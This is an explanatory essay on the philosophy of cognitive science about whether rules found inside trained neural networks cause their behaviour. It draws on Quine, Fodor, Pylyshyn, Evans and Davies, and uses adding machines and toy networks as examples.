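# Whether rule-like structure inside trained neural networks causes their behaviour

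## What it means for a rule to guide a network's behaviour

A neural network is a computing system of many simple connected units. It gets its behaviour from training on examples, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions a programmer wrote. Trained networks often behave as if they followed rules. For example, a network trained on English verbs may add "-ed" to verbs that were not in its training data, and one trained on sums may correctly answer new ones. Researchers sometimes find a pattern in such a network's internal states that matches the rule. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have asked whether such a pattern produces the behaviour or only helps observers describe it.

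### Two adding machines

Take two machines that add single digits. Each accepts two digits from 0 to 9 and prints their sum. The first holds a table of 100 stored answers, one for each ordered pair of digits, and prints whatever stands in the matching cell. The second has a counting wheel. It sets the wheel to the first digit, moves it forward one place at a time for as many steps as the second digit, and prints the number where the wheel stops. For 3 and 5 the wheel starts at 3, passes 4, 5, 6 and 7, and stops at 8. The machines agree on all 100 sums, yet most people would say that only the second uses a rule for addition. (Addition by table is a real engineering choice. IBM's engineers took it in 1959 for the 1620 computer, which had no binary adder circuits, according to the electronics site All About Circuits.)

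The two machines print the same answers, so the answers cannot make the difference. LibreTexts' *Algorithms from Artifacts* points out that infinitely many algorithms can in principle compute the same mapping from inputs to outputs, so watching these will not reveal which algorithm a closed device uses. By-products of the computation, such as the time it takes, can reveal this. The counting machine needs nine steps for 2 + 9 and one step for 2 + 1, while the table takes the same time for both. Damage reveals even more. If the wheel wears so that it skips from 7 to 9, every sum that counts past 7 comes out one too high, which affects 44 of the 100 sums, while damage to one cell of the table spoils only one.

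The philosopher Pruss (2020) doubts that a computer uses one algorithm rather than another independently of how someone interprets it. If the reading of its two signal levels is swapped, so that what counted as 1 now counts as 0, every AND gate becomes an OR gate and vice versa, and the circuit for adding computes some stranger operation. A computer that did decimal addition by one algorithm before the swap does it by another afterwards. Pruss has a point about the names of the operations, but part of the difference between the wheel and the table is physical, because 44 answers depend on one notch however the wheel's numbers are relabelled, and no relabelling will make the table's cells depend on one another.

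### Fitting and guiding

Behaviour is *rule-conforming* if it fits a rule, whatever produces it, and *rule-guided* if something inside the system embodies the rule and produces the behaviour. The planets are the standard example of mere conformity, one the philosopher Jerry Fodor also used. Newton's laws describe their orbits concisely, but nothing inside a planet embodies those laws and steers it. De Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, places a falling stone at one end of a scale and a cook who works from a memorised recipe at the other. The hard cases lie in between. For example, a cyclist who stays upright conforms to the rule that the curvature of the path should be proportional to the angle of imbalance divided by the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist could state that rule, and nobody learns to ride by applying it.

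The philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished between rules that *fit* behaviour, meaning they describe it truly, and rules that *guide* it, meaning they are among its causes. He imagined Danish schoolboys learning English from two grammars, one in the old Latin style and one by the linguist Otto Jespersen, that pick out exactly the same infinite set of well-formed sentences. Boys at one school learn from the first grammar and boys at another from the second, and they all end up speaking alike. Both grammars fit the speech of every boy, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, but they don't guide it, except for the little grammar those speakers learned at school.

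Quine held that a rule guides behaviour only if the behaver knows the rule and can state it. Neither adding machine meets this condition. A language model is harder to classify, because it can state the rule for addition when asked. But Quine also required the rule to cause the behaviour, and stating the rule correctly does not show that it produced the model's sums.

Quine was criticising the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers unconsciously have one particular grammar in mind, even where another would yield all the same sentences. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what would count as evidence for it. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Both grammars allow the same sentences, so speakers' judgements about which sentences are well formed cannot settle which grammar they have in mind. Asking speakers which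 division is real does not help either, because the linguist does not yet know what the question means. Quine allowed that a speaker's readiness to accept some transformations or inferences and not others might settle it. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, argues against the usual verdict that Chomsky answered Quine. The philosopher Martin Davies later proposed looking for the deciding difference in the speaker's internal mechanism.

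Quine's demand is easier to meet for a trained network than it was for a speaker in 1970. An experimenter can record every internal state of the network and alter any of them, so the evidence is not limited to the network's outputs.

### Whether the rule must be written down

In *Understanding "Rules"*, the psychologists Hahn and Chater (1998) kept Quine's requirement that a rule cause the behaviour it guides, but dropped his requirement that the behaver be able to state the rule. In their example, one driver stops at a red light because she knows the traffic regulations, so she follows the rule. Another driver has never heard of the regulations and stops because he finds the colour pretty, so his behaviour only accords with the rule.

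Hahn and Chater use "rule" to mean a *statement* of a regularity, which the system itself contains in some suitable format. For them, a regularity alone is never enough to make a rule. Their example is the English past tense. Most verbs take "-ed", so a theorist can easily posit an inner rule, "add -ed". But a system could also store known verbs with their past tenses and inflect each new verb like the stored verb that sounds most similar. Such a system could do just as well on new words, even on an invented verb such as "spling", without containing any rule.

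Hahn and Chater adapt a test from Chomsky to find out whether an inner statement of the rule is at work. They ask whether the best available theory of the behaviour invokes a representation of the rule and procedures that use it. Any evidence may count, including how fast the system learns, which cases are hard for it and how well it tolerates noisy data. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, objects to a proposal that defined rule use by such consequences, which are only evidence for it. The test also needs a fixed level of description, because any computation can run on a system of if-then rules. Someone could program the similarity-based system for verbs that way, but it would be wrong to conclude that its past tenses were rule-based.

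This is a rather thin account of causation. A representation counts as a cause if it has a place in a good explanation, even if nobody has changed it to see whether the behaviour changes. In 1998, researchers studying human minds may have had little other evidence to use.

On their account, neither adding machine follows a rule. The table fails, as one would hope. In a companion paper, *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater (1998) require the condition of a rule to be more abstract than the cases it covers, and they call a store whose every entry covers a single case a "memory bank". They grant elsewhere that the contrast has degrees, with a succinct function such as x = 2y at one extreme and an infinite random look-up table at the other. More surprisingly, the counting machine also fails, because its procedure is built into the wheel and they hold that "mere procedures" do not amount to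 following a rule. To pass, the machine would need an *explicit rule*, meaning that it would have to contain the instruction "move forward one place for each unit of the second digit" as a string of symbols, and some other part would have to read the string and carry it out.

A system cannot contain a statement of every rule it uses. De Sousa recalls Lewis Carroll's fable in which a tortoise accepts "p" and "if p then q" but will not conclude "q" until Achilles writes down, as a further premise, the rule that licenses the step. The tortoise can then demand another rule for using that premise, and so on without end. Every computer therefore depends on some parts that work in a certain way without a stated rule. The philosopher Robert Cummins, whom de Sousa quotes, concludes that a cook may execute a recipe that is "not represented in the cook or anywhere else". Hahn and Chater can accept that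 such steps exist and deny that anyone *follows* them. But their distinction then groups the counting wheel with the planets and misses the difference between the wheel and the table. For that reason, the definition of "rule-guided" above is wider than theirs and covers a rule that some mechanism embodies, whether or not the system contains a statement of it.

### What there is inside a network

The question of written and unwritten rules matters for networks because nobody writes a rule into them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains, each unit in a network has an *activation*, which is a number, and each connection between units has a *weight*, a positive or negative number that sets its strength. To get its own activation, a unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and passes the sum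 through a simple function:

activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

The function f might replace negative sums with zero, for example. Input units receive the problem and output units give the answer. The units in between form one or more *hidden layers*, and deep networks have from five to several hundred of these.

Training starts with random weights. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. The usual method for calculating these shifts is *backpropagation*, which works from the output layer back towards the input. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network on the past tenses of 460 English verbs, most of them regular, without giving it the rule "add -ed". After about 200 rounds it got them right, and it did fairly well on new verbs. Along the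 way it made errors such as "broked", much as children do.

A hidden unit seldom represents just one thing. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, represented vowels with one characteristic pattern of activity across all its hidden units and consonants with another, rather than using a single unit for each. In a *distributed representation* like this, many units together represent each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things.

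This design is compatible with both the table and the counting wheel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise the answer for every item in a large data set, even when an experimenter has assigned the answers at random. A network that adds correctly may have memorised its sums, learned a general procedure, or done some of both.

The same goes for the *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of activations, the *residual stream*, for each token's position. Each layer reads from the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so later layers can use it. Layers have two main kinds of component. An *attention head* moves information between positions. At each position, it scores that position and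 the earlier ones, then brings in a blend of information from them, weighted by the scores. An *MLP layer* (for "multilayer perceptron") is a small network with one hidden layer that processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. To continue the text "3 + 5 =", the transformer has to bring information about both digits to the last position, which only attention heads can do. Whether it then looks up the answer or calculates it depends on the weights that training has produced.

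Some researchers have thought it pointless to ask whether networks have rules. Hahn and Chater quote Jeffrey Elman and colleagues, who argued in a 1996 book that every network has rules with causal effect, because a network computes a function, functions are rules, and the weights obviously cause the behaviour. Hahn and Chater reply that by this reasoning the planets "have" the law of gravitation. They then look for a statement of a rule in the parts of a standard backpropagation network and find no good candidate. The hidden units seem to hold intermediate results, whereas a rule ought to concern the steps between results. The weights do govern those steps, but a purely causal account of the weights appears to explain everything without treating them as statements of anything.

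They add that rule-based systems can learn a new rule by being told it and can generalise across very dissimilar cases, and that backpropagation networks do neither. Part of this is out of date, since a user can now type a new rule into a language model's prompt and the model will often apply it. The argument about hidden units and weights does not depend on the size of the network, so it still counts against explicit rules in the weights. It does not settle whether a network can embody a rule that is not explicitly represented anywhere in it.

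### Three questions to keep apart

Comparing a rule's predictions with a network's outputs on enough test cases will show whether the rule *describes* the network's behaviour, at least for inputs of the same kind. Whether anything inside the network *corresponds* to the rule depends on its activations and weights. For example, an investigator might find a state that always matches the number a count has reached. Finding such a state does not show that it *causes* the behaviour.

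The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose a mechanic adds a counting wheel to the first adding machine, the one with the table. The wheel turns with every sum but isn't connected to the printer. The rule for addition describes the machine's output perfectly, and the wheel inside goes through the steps of the rule and stops at the right number every time. But if the wheel is jammed, the machine still prints the same 100 answers.

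## Fodor's argument that stored rules cause behaviour in serial machines

In an ordinary computer, a rule can be stored in memory as a string of symbols that controls what the machine does. Anyone can check this by changing the string and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Jerry Fodor based much of his account of the mind on the fact that stored rules can control behaviour in this way.

### One instruction, step by step

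A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Take a very simple one whose memory consists of numbered cells, each holding three digits. When the machine treats the contents of a cell as an instruction, the first digit selects an operation (1 for add, 2 for subtract) and the other two give the cell to operate on. So 120 amounts to "add whatever is in cell 20". The machine also has a counter, which holds the cell number of the next instruction, and an accumulator, which holds the running result. Suppose the counter stands at 07, cell 07 holds 120, cell 20 holds 3 and the accumulator holds 5. The machine then does four things:

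1. *Fetch.* The control circuit copies the contents of cell 07 into a register and moves the counter on to 08.
2. *Decode.* The digit 1 in the register switches on the adding circuit, and the digits 20 open the line from cell 20.
3. *Execute.* The adding circuit receives 5 from the accumulator and 3 from cell 20, and produces 8.
4. *Write.* The 8 replaces the 5 in the accumulator.

Changing the string in cell 07 from 120 to 220, and nothing else, leaves 2 in the accumulator. It also makes the machine subtract whatever other numbers it works on at that point in the program. Changing the 3 in cell 20 would alter one answer, but the machine would still add. If cell 50 holds a second copy of 120 but the counter never reaches that cell, changing the copy does nothing, because a string in memory causes behaviour only if the circuits reach it.

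The wiring of the decoder, rather than anything stored in memory, makes the machine add when it reads a 1. Some processors look up each operation in a further store of smaller instructions, called microcode, but wiring still carries out the microcode.

The cognitive scientist Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, took this sort of machine as the clear case of an explicit rule. In his view there is nothing mysterious about calling the rule "written down" in the computer and "read" during processing. His condition is fairly strict, though. Each symbol in the rule must correspond to a distinct physical property of the system, and the way the symbols combine must correspond to a physical relation between those properties. If F gives the physical state that encodes an expression, then

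F[P & Q] = R(F[P], F[Q])

where R is the physical relation that encodes "&" wherever it occurs. The toy computer meets a simple version of this condition. The operation and the address have separate places in the cell, and the circuits respond to each separately, so changing the first digit changes the operation and leaves the address as it was.

### The little man's library

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting instructions. A person can also consult instructions intelligently or stupidly, so consulting them would seem to require further instructions, and so on for ever.

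Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, answered with a deliberately silly story about tying one's shoes. A little man lives in the head and keeps a library. When his owner wants to tie his shoes, the little man takes down the pamphlet on shoe-tying and works through it, and each instruction leads him to set off some mechanism that moves the hands. Without the joke, the argument runs roughly as follows:

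1. People can tie their shoes without being able to say how they do it.
2. A good explanation of the ability specifies instructions for tying shoes, down to steps so simple that the nervous system needs no further instructions for them.
3. Something in the person must apply the instructions. The little man stands in for whatever does this until psychologists can describe it.
4. If a machine that used these instructions simulated the person well enough, it would be reasonable to infer like causes from like effects, and so to conclude that the person has the instructions and uses them too.

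Stich and Nichols describe Fodor's account as perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explanation by tacit knowledge. The word "tacit" can mislead, because Fodor meant that the person cannot report the rule. The rule itself is explicit, since in Fodor's example it is written in a pamphlet that the little man reads.

Fodor admitted that he knew of no correct theory of the faculties that the little man stands in for, but the computer shows what such a theory could look like. Its decoder applies instructions without understanding them and needs no pamphlet on how to read pamphlets, so Ryle's regress stops there. In Fodor's account, the library has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking it fluently, because the fluent speaker does the same thing as the beginner, only better. If speaking Latin well needed its own instructions, then doing that well would need more.

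The weak point is step 4. The table and the counting wheel produce the same sums, so a machine can give the same answers as a person without those answers having the same causes. The simulation has to match the person in more than outputs. Pylyshyn calls a close enough match *strong equivalence*, meaning that the two systems go through the same steps, using the same basic operations, to get from input to output. Timing may provide evidence of this, as it does for the counting wheel. But then the inference to a stored rule depends on that further evidence, which Fodor's story does not guarantee we will find.

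### No computation without representation

Fodor (1975), in *The Language of Thought*, gave a broader argument, of which the first four steps matter most here:

1. The only psychological models of thinking that are even remotely plausible treat it as computation.
2. Computation needs a medium, which means a system of representations.
3. Remotely plausible theories are better than no theories at all.
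4. So psychologists are provisionally committed to the view that organisms have a system of representations.

Fodor thought the third step self-evident and the fourth a consequence of the others, so he concentrated on the first two. His main example was considered choice, in which a person believes that certain actions are open to her, works out the probable consequences of each, ranks those consequences, and picks an action based on the ranking and the probabilities. To do this she must represent actions she has not taken and outcomes that may never happen, a point Fodor summed up as "No representations, no computations." Behaviourist psychologists, who explained actions as trained responses to the environment, could not explain this kind of choice, because an outcome that never happens cannot be a stimulus.

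Fodor added that the system of representations must be rather like a language. People can consider what to do in situations they have never met, so there can be no fixed limit on how many situations they can represent. They also have to describe those situations, and a description refers to things and can be true or false of them.

All of this concerns the representations the agent computes with, which are of the situation, the options and the outcomes. It doesn't cover the function that takes her from the ranking and the probabilities to a choice. A circuit could compare the options and pick the best without any sentence in the machine stating that rule.

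Fodor also held that organisms differ from planets because a representation of the rule an organism follows helps cause its behaviour. The computer with 120 in cell 07 shows that a physical system can work this way. But someone could accept all four steps and still deny that organisms do, because the steps require only represented data.

The first step is also dated. In 1975 few psychologists saw networks that learn from examples as serious models of thinking, but many do now. Whether this hurts the argument depends on what counts as a medium of computation. If patterns of activation across a hidden layer count, networks meet the second step's requirement just as computers do, and the argument gives no reason to expect stored sentences in either people or networks.

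### What a classical machine has to write down

Thirteen years later Fodor separated rules from data much more sharply. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) defended what they called *classical architecture*, a design in which processes operate on symbol structures according to how those structures are built. One of their examples is a machine that writes "P" whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears on its tape. Given "A&B" it writes "A", and given "(AvBvC)&(DvEvF)" it writes "(AvBvC)" by the same operation. The machine is classical, but its tape holds only premises and conclusions, not the rule "from P&Q, infer P".

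Fodor and Pylyshyn's opponents were the *connectionists*, who modelled the mind with neural networks. James McClelland and his colleagues had written that knowledge is traditionally seen as a body of rules that processing mechanisms consult, whereas they saw it as lying in the connections between units. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this misdescribes the traditional, or classical, view. They argued that an engineer can wire in a classical machine's entire program, so long as the program doesn't have to modify or examine itself, but that the data must be represented explicitly. For example, a classical program that parses English must represent the structure of each sentence it parses, but the theory doesn't require it to represent the grammar.

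They went further and held that some rules *must* be implicit in any machine, because otherwise it would face the regress in Lewis Carroll's fable of the tortoise. In the toy computer, the regress ends at the decoder. A programmer could store the rule that 1 means "add" as a line of text, but some circuit would still have to respond to that line.

So an implicit rule is no evidence against a classical architecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought an explicit one would be "very embarrassing for Connectionists", because networks by definition can neither encode a rule as symbols nor apply a rule encoded that way. But they allow in a footnote that a network might do both by implementing a classical machine first. This exception makes finding an explicit rule in a network less embarrassing, because Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the network was implementing a classical machine, and a connectionist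 could reply that it was still a network.

They suggested that evidence of explicit rules might come from how people acquire abilities, since linguists and learning theorists commonly assumed that a child learning a language acquires a system of rules. But a child could have such a system without the rules being explicitly encoded, and in a talk that same year Pylyshyn said he knew of no argument that the rules of phonology, morphology or syntax are encoded that way. He thought the brain probably encodes parts of a sentence's structure explicitly, as data, while the rules that produce this structure may be built into the system.

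In both 1975 and 1988, Fodor argued that thinking requires representations of whatever the thinking is about. The two arguments conflict over what distinguishes an organism from a planet. If the difference is that the organism contains a representation of its rule, then a classical machine with its program wired in falls in the same category as a planet. Fodor and Pylyshyn could not have wanted that conclusion, and their 1988 paper contains a better distinction. They remark that states representing goals help to cause what people do, and that no such states help to cause what a river does. This distinction separates wired-in machines from planets, but it relies on a represented goal or fact, where Fodor had relied on a represented rule.

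### Compiled, simulated and missing rules

Programmers usually write something like "total = total + price" rather than strings like 120, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions. The original text helps to produce the program, but the machine fetches only the translation when the program runs. Deleting the text after translation doesn't stop the computer from adding up the prices.

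Sometimes the compiled program doesn't even contain a translation of what the programmer wrote. If a programmer writes a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 10, a good compiler may work out the answer in advance and replace the loop with 55, which is in effect a table with one entry.

Whether a machine contains an explicit rule therefore depends on how the rule is formulated. Pylyshyn distinguishes claims of different strengths. The weakest is that a set of rules together yields the right behaviour. A stronger claim is that each rule has its own counterpart inside the system, so that it matters whether there are 30 rules or 40. Evidence for this might come from adding or deleting rules one at a time. The strongest claim, explicit encoding, is that the parts of each rule also have counterparts. A compiled program can meet this last condition for its machine code but not for the source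 code the programmer wrote.

The *Turing machine*, Alan Turing's idealised computer, gives a clearer case. It has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. A fixed table of instructions determines what the head does next. Aizawa (1994), in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, considers machines whose tapes represent numbers as runs of 1s with 0s around them, so that 11 is two and 111 is three. Such a machine can add two and three by starting with 11 0 111, changing the 0 in the middle to a 1, and erasing the last 1, which leaves five 1s. The tape never contains an instruction. Aizawa counts the machine as *governed* by rules, because its instructions are part of what causally operates in it, but not by explicit rules. He distinguishes both kinds of rule governance from rule *description*, such as a list of the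 output for every input, which does not specify the mechanism.

Turing also proved that there is a universal machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine given a description of that machine's table on its tape. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the universal machine stores its target's rules explicitly, while the target itself may contain no explicit rules. If an engineer wants every sum to come out one too high, she can rewrite the part of the universal machine's tape that calls for erasing the last 1, but on the original adding machine she has to rebuild the head. The two machines give the same answers by what is in one sense the same procedure, but only the universal machine has that procedure written down, and even it has a table of its own that isn't on its tape.

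The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a harder case in his review of *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program had complained about a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was true and useful, since an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But no string in the program meant anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency resulted from many other computations. Dennett saw no reason to expect a closer match between people's beliefs and what goes on in their heads.

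Fodor's reply to Dennett in *Psychosemantics* (1987) is similar to the argument in his 1988 paper with Pylyshyn. If a chess program never uses a rule about its queen, it needn't contain one. It does need explicit representations of the board and of possible positions, because its computations run on those. This seems right about the program, but Fodor thereby concedes that a rule can predict a machine's behaviour, and people can sensibly use it to explain the machine's moves, even if the machine doesn't store the rule. Another program might contain the line "get the queen out early" and open its games in the same way. To tell the two programs apart, someone would have to look for the line, delete it and check whether the program still brought its queen out early.

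### Whether anything in the machine understands the rule

Dennett also worried about who reads the strings. Marks on paper represent something because people take them to. If strings in the head needed a reader who understands them, the theory would explain a mind by putting another mind inside it. Dennett denied that they need such a reader, and described inner representations as "self-understanding".

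In *Issues in the Foundations of Cognitive Psychology* (1981), a doctoral thesis that Fodor supervised, Stabler rejects this as incoherent because it leaves representations that nobody interprets. On Stabler's account, the theorist is the interpreter. A calculator's states affect one another so that their changes match arithmetic, which is why people find it useful to read them as numbers. The calculator itself does not take its states to stand for numbers, just as a tape recorder does not take the pattern on its tape to stand for a speech.

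Stabler takes one example from Dennett, a signal in the locust, discussed by the neuroscientists Perkel and Bullock, that accurately codes the position of the wings. When experimenters blocked the signal and put random input in its place, the locust flew as well as before. Dennett concluded that the information a scientist gets from a signal may differ from the information the insect gets from it. Stabler concludes only that the signal is a representation the insect doesn't use. On either reading, the signal is like the disconnected counting wheel, because it accurately matched the wings' position but made no difference to how well the locust flew.

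The drawback of Stabler's answer is that if people outside the machine supply the meaning of 120, then the physical form of the digits moves the machine, not the fact that they mean "add the contents of cell 20". The philosopher John Searle took this further in "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?" (1990). A physicist examining a computer finds voltages, and someone has to decide to treat them as 0s and 1s. Searle argued that the symbols as such therefore cause nothing, and that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. He also argued that if any pattern that someone can map onto a program counts as running it, even the molecules in a wall are running a word processor.

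The wall is the easy part to answer, because someone who maps a program onto a stretch of molecular motion has only matched the steps that happened to occur. He cannot point to a piece of the wall and predict that altering it will turn addition into subtraction for all later inputs, as one can with cell 07. Searle granted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought symbols would still exist only relative to an observer.

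He may be right about that, but the reply to Pruss applies here too. Every later run depends on the state of cell 07, whatever people call the operation, and that is all Fodor's causal claim requires. The claim does not establish that the machine understands its instructions. Searle held that following a rule takes understanding, so for him computers only act in accord with procedures. This use of "rule-following" is narrower than the sense at issue in *rule-guided*, and it does not settle whether stored rules cause the machine's behaviour.

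### Evidence that people use stored rules

Stabler's best-known doubt is about people. In "How Are Grammars Represented?" (1983), he accepted that a computer could store a grammar and use it to process sentences, but denied that there was good evidence that people do. Linguists had appealed to people's ability to understand sentences, the form of the rules in their own theories and the way children acquire language. Stabler argued that none of this supports the claim that a grammar governs speakers as a stored program governs a computer, because a system with no stored grammar might process sentences just as well.

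Pylyshyn reports that Stabler himself later designed a program that explicitly encodes the principles of one of Chomsky's theories of syntax and refers to them as it parses. So explicit encoding is possible in principle. But the program doesn't resolve the doubt about evidence, and Pylyshyn didn't claim to resolve it for grammar.

Pylyshyn thought he had a test for reasoning. Some regularities in what people do change rationally when their beliefs change, and he calls these *cognitively penetrable*. For example, he would not have travelled to the conference where he gave his talk if someone had persuaded him that it was cancelled, whether or not it was. But no change in belief would stop perceived red and yellow from mixing to orange. He also cites experiments in which people scan a mental image. They normally take longer to scan between points that are further apart, but this effect can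 disappear when experimenters ask them to imagine a situation in which they believe attention would switch instantly. Pylyshyn concludes that the usual delay reflects what people believe about looking at real scenes and is not a fixed property of mental images.

Early vision, by contrast, works as if it assumed, for example, that light usually comes from above, but nobody thinks it consults a stored statement of that assumption. Nor does the assumption change with what the viewer believes about the scene.

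This is good evidence that beliefs affect behaviour, and that something must explain how. It is weaker evidence for stored rules, because news of a cancelled conference changes a premise, and a person with wired-in ways of reasoning could also respond to a new premise.

In "Connectionism, Explicit Rules, and Symbolic Manipulation" (1993), Robert Hadley looked at cases where the rule changes. For example, someone can be told to tap the table once for each leg whenever she hears the name of an animal, unless the animal can fly. She has probably never met a rule of this form, but she can start following it at once. Hadley argued that building or training a network to embody a rule takes far longer. He concluded that people must quickly form an explicit internal representation of the new rule and have some general mechanism for applying rules they haven't met before. He added that if people have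 such a mechanism, they probably use it often.

His point about speed is strong against networks that can learn a new rule only by changing their weights. But a network could acquire the general mechanism slowly, through training, and then receive each new rule as a pattern of activation. Language models do something like this when they apply a rule from the prompt, since their weights stay fixed. The prompt is a stored string, and changing it usually changes the output, so it is one of the output's causes. It is less clear whether the network carries out the string in anything like the way a computer carries out 120.

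Hadley's further suggestion that explicit rules are common in everyday thinking is more doubtful. A learner driver may recite the steps for changing gear. After a year of practice she no longer recites them, and her earlier ability to follow them does not show that she still does.

### A network with no stored rules

Fodor's argument is sound for serial machines. A string can encode a rule and cause a machine to behave in accordance with it, without an inner mind that understands the string. This answers Ryle, who thought the idea led to a regress. But the argument shows only that a system can work this way. To find out whether a particular system does, one has to find the string and the parts that respond to it.

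Having only weights doesn't mean that a trained network can only conform to rules, though Fodor's comparison with the planets encourages that conclusion. As he and Pylyshyn point out, a classical machine may have no stored rules either. Their main objection to networks is that networks lack representations built out of meaningful parts, and so can't explain why people who can think one thought can think related ones. Even if they are right, something in a network might still embody a rule.

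Aizawa argues that every network whose activation patterns have been given meanings is governed by rules, because those meanings and the rules by which units respond to one another together determine which representations lead to which. But this sense of "rule" is too weak to settle much, since a table of stored answers also has a rule for each entry. Aizawa was answering the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson, who held that a rule had to be general enough to belong in a computer program, which excluded a bare list of inputs and outputs.

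The Turing machine that adds passes that stricter test. It erases the last 1 in every sum, and if an engineer disables that step, every answer is one too high. This is the same kind of evidence she gets by changing 120 to 220 in the stored-program computer, even though the adding machine has no instructions on its tape.

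## Unwritten rules as shared causal mechanisms

The adding Turing machine uses the same step for every sum. In the 1980s the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies based an account of unwritten rules on this kind of shared dependence. They asked how speakers could be using one theory of their language rather than another without being able to state either.

### A language with a hundred sentences

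Evans (1981), in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, imagined a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry. The predicate "F" means bald and "G" means happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald and "Gb" means that Harry is happy.

A linguist could set out the meanings in two ways. She could list 100 axioms, one per sentence, the first being that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. Or she could build the meanings from parts, which takes 21 axioms. Ten specify what each name refers to, ten specify what each predicate is true of, and one covers the combination: a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of whatever its name refers to. Both theories give the same meanings for the same sentences. As with Quine's two grammars,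 the speakers' finished command of the language gives no reason to prefer either theory.

Evans looked for a difference in what produces that command. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains that Evans used "disposition" to mean an underlying state that causes the behaviour. According to the list, a speaker therefore has 100 separate states, whereas according to the theory built from parts she has 20, one for each word. Two of these 20 states help to cause her understanding of any given sentence, and each state contributes to her understanding of ten sentences.

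These hypotheses predict different patterns of learning and loss. A speaker with 20 states who has learned "Fa" and "Gb" should understand "Fb" and "Ga" the first time she hears them, whereas a speaker with 100 states would have to learn each separately. If an injury destroys the state for "a", the speaker with 20 states loses all ten sentences about John, and if it also destroys the state for "F", she loses 19. The speaker with 100 states might also lose 19 sentences, but there is no reason to expect those sentences to share any words.

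In a 1987 paper subtitled "Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?", Davies added evidence from how speakers revise their understanding of a language. The five per cent is one axiom in about twenty. A theorist can drop the axiom for combining names with predicates by writing the combination into each predicate's axiom, so that the axiom for "F" gives the truth conditions of "F" joined to any name. That leaves 20 axioms, and learning or forgetting a word would look the same on either version. But if speakers discovered that joining a predicate to a name describes how things were yesterday rather than now, a speaker with one state for the combination could correct all 100 sentences with one change, while a speaker with the combination built into ten predicates would need ten changes and might make only some of them.

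Wright had noticed that the axiom for combining words was awkward for Evans, who described only 20 states for 21 axioms. The states for the words already lead the speaker to combine them correctly, so there is no separate state for the combining axiom to describe. Evidence from revision supplies one, since it shows a state that could change while every word kept its meaning.

### What the shared state adds

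Evans did not think that speakers who tacitly know the axioms believe them. He compared these speakers with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. The rat only avoids the food, whereas a person who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from her family or take small daily doses to build up immunity, depending on what else she believes and wants. Similarly, a speaker's state for "a" only helps her understand sentences containing "a". This makes the account easier to apply to a network, because nobody has to show that the network believes anything.

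Wright agreed that evidence about learning and loss would be significant, but he doubted that it would support the theory built from parts. A linguist could keep her list of 100 axioms and predict the same losses as that theory by adding a hypothesis about causes, for example that a single state of the nervous system is involved in understanding every sentence that contains "a".

He is right about loss, but revision is harder to explain with the list. Suppose the speaker learns that "a" names Jack, not John. The theory built from parts predicts what each of the ten sentences will now mean to her, for example that "Fa" will mean that Jack is bald. The list with its added hypothesis predicts only that the ten meanings will change together. To predict the new meanings, the linguist has to specify what the shared state contributes to each sentence, which amounts to stating the axiom for "a".

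Evans also thought that a complete account of the nervous system would decide the matter. Wright thought this was backwards, because patterns of learning and loss would determine which account of the nervous system to accept. Trained networks support Wright's view, since an experimenter can print every weight in a network without learning which weights work together as one mechanism. To find out, she has to change some of them and see which outputs change.

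### Davies's three conditions

Davies applied the idea to neural networks in "Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks" (1990) and returned to it in "Two Notions of Implicit Rules" (1995). He placed tacit knowledge of a rule between mere conformity and an explicit rule, and set three conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) illustrates these conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin".

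One of Davies's conditions, which he called *semantic description*, is that the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something. They do here, since the prompts are about landmarks and the answers are names of cities. Their meanings also sort them into patterns, so "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" belong together despite their different wording.

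The main condition is *causal systematicity*. Take several transitions from input to output that share a pattern. Davies asked whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. If inputs i₁, i₂, …, iₙ lead to outputs o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, the process is causally systematic relative to the pattern when one mechanism M lies on every path:

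i₁ → M → o₁, i₂ → M → o₂, …, iₙ → M → oₙ

A network that had memorised its answers would have a separate mechanism for each pair. A *tacit rule* is a rule embodied in a single mechanism but not stated anywhere in the system. The counting wheel embodies a tacit rule for addition, but the table of 100 sums does not.

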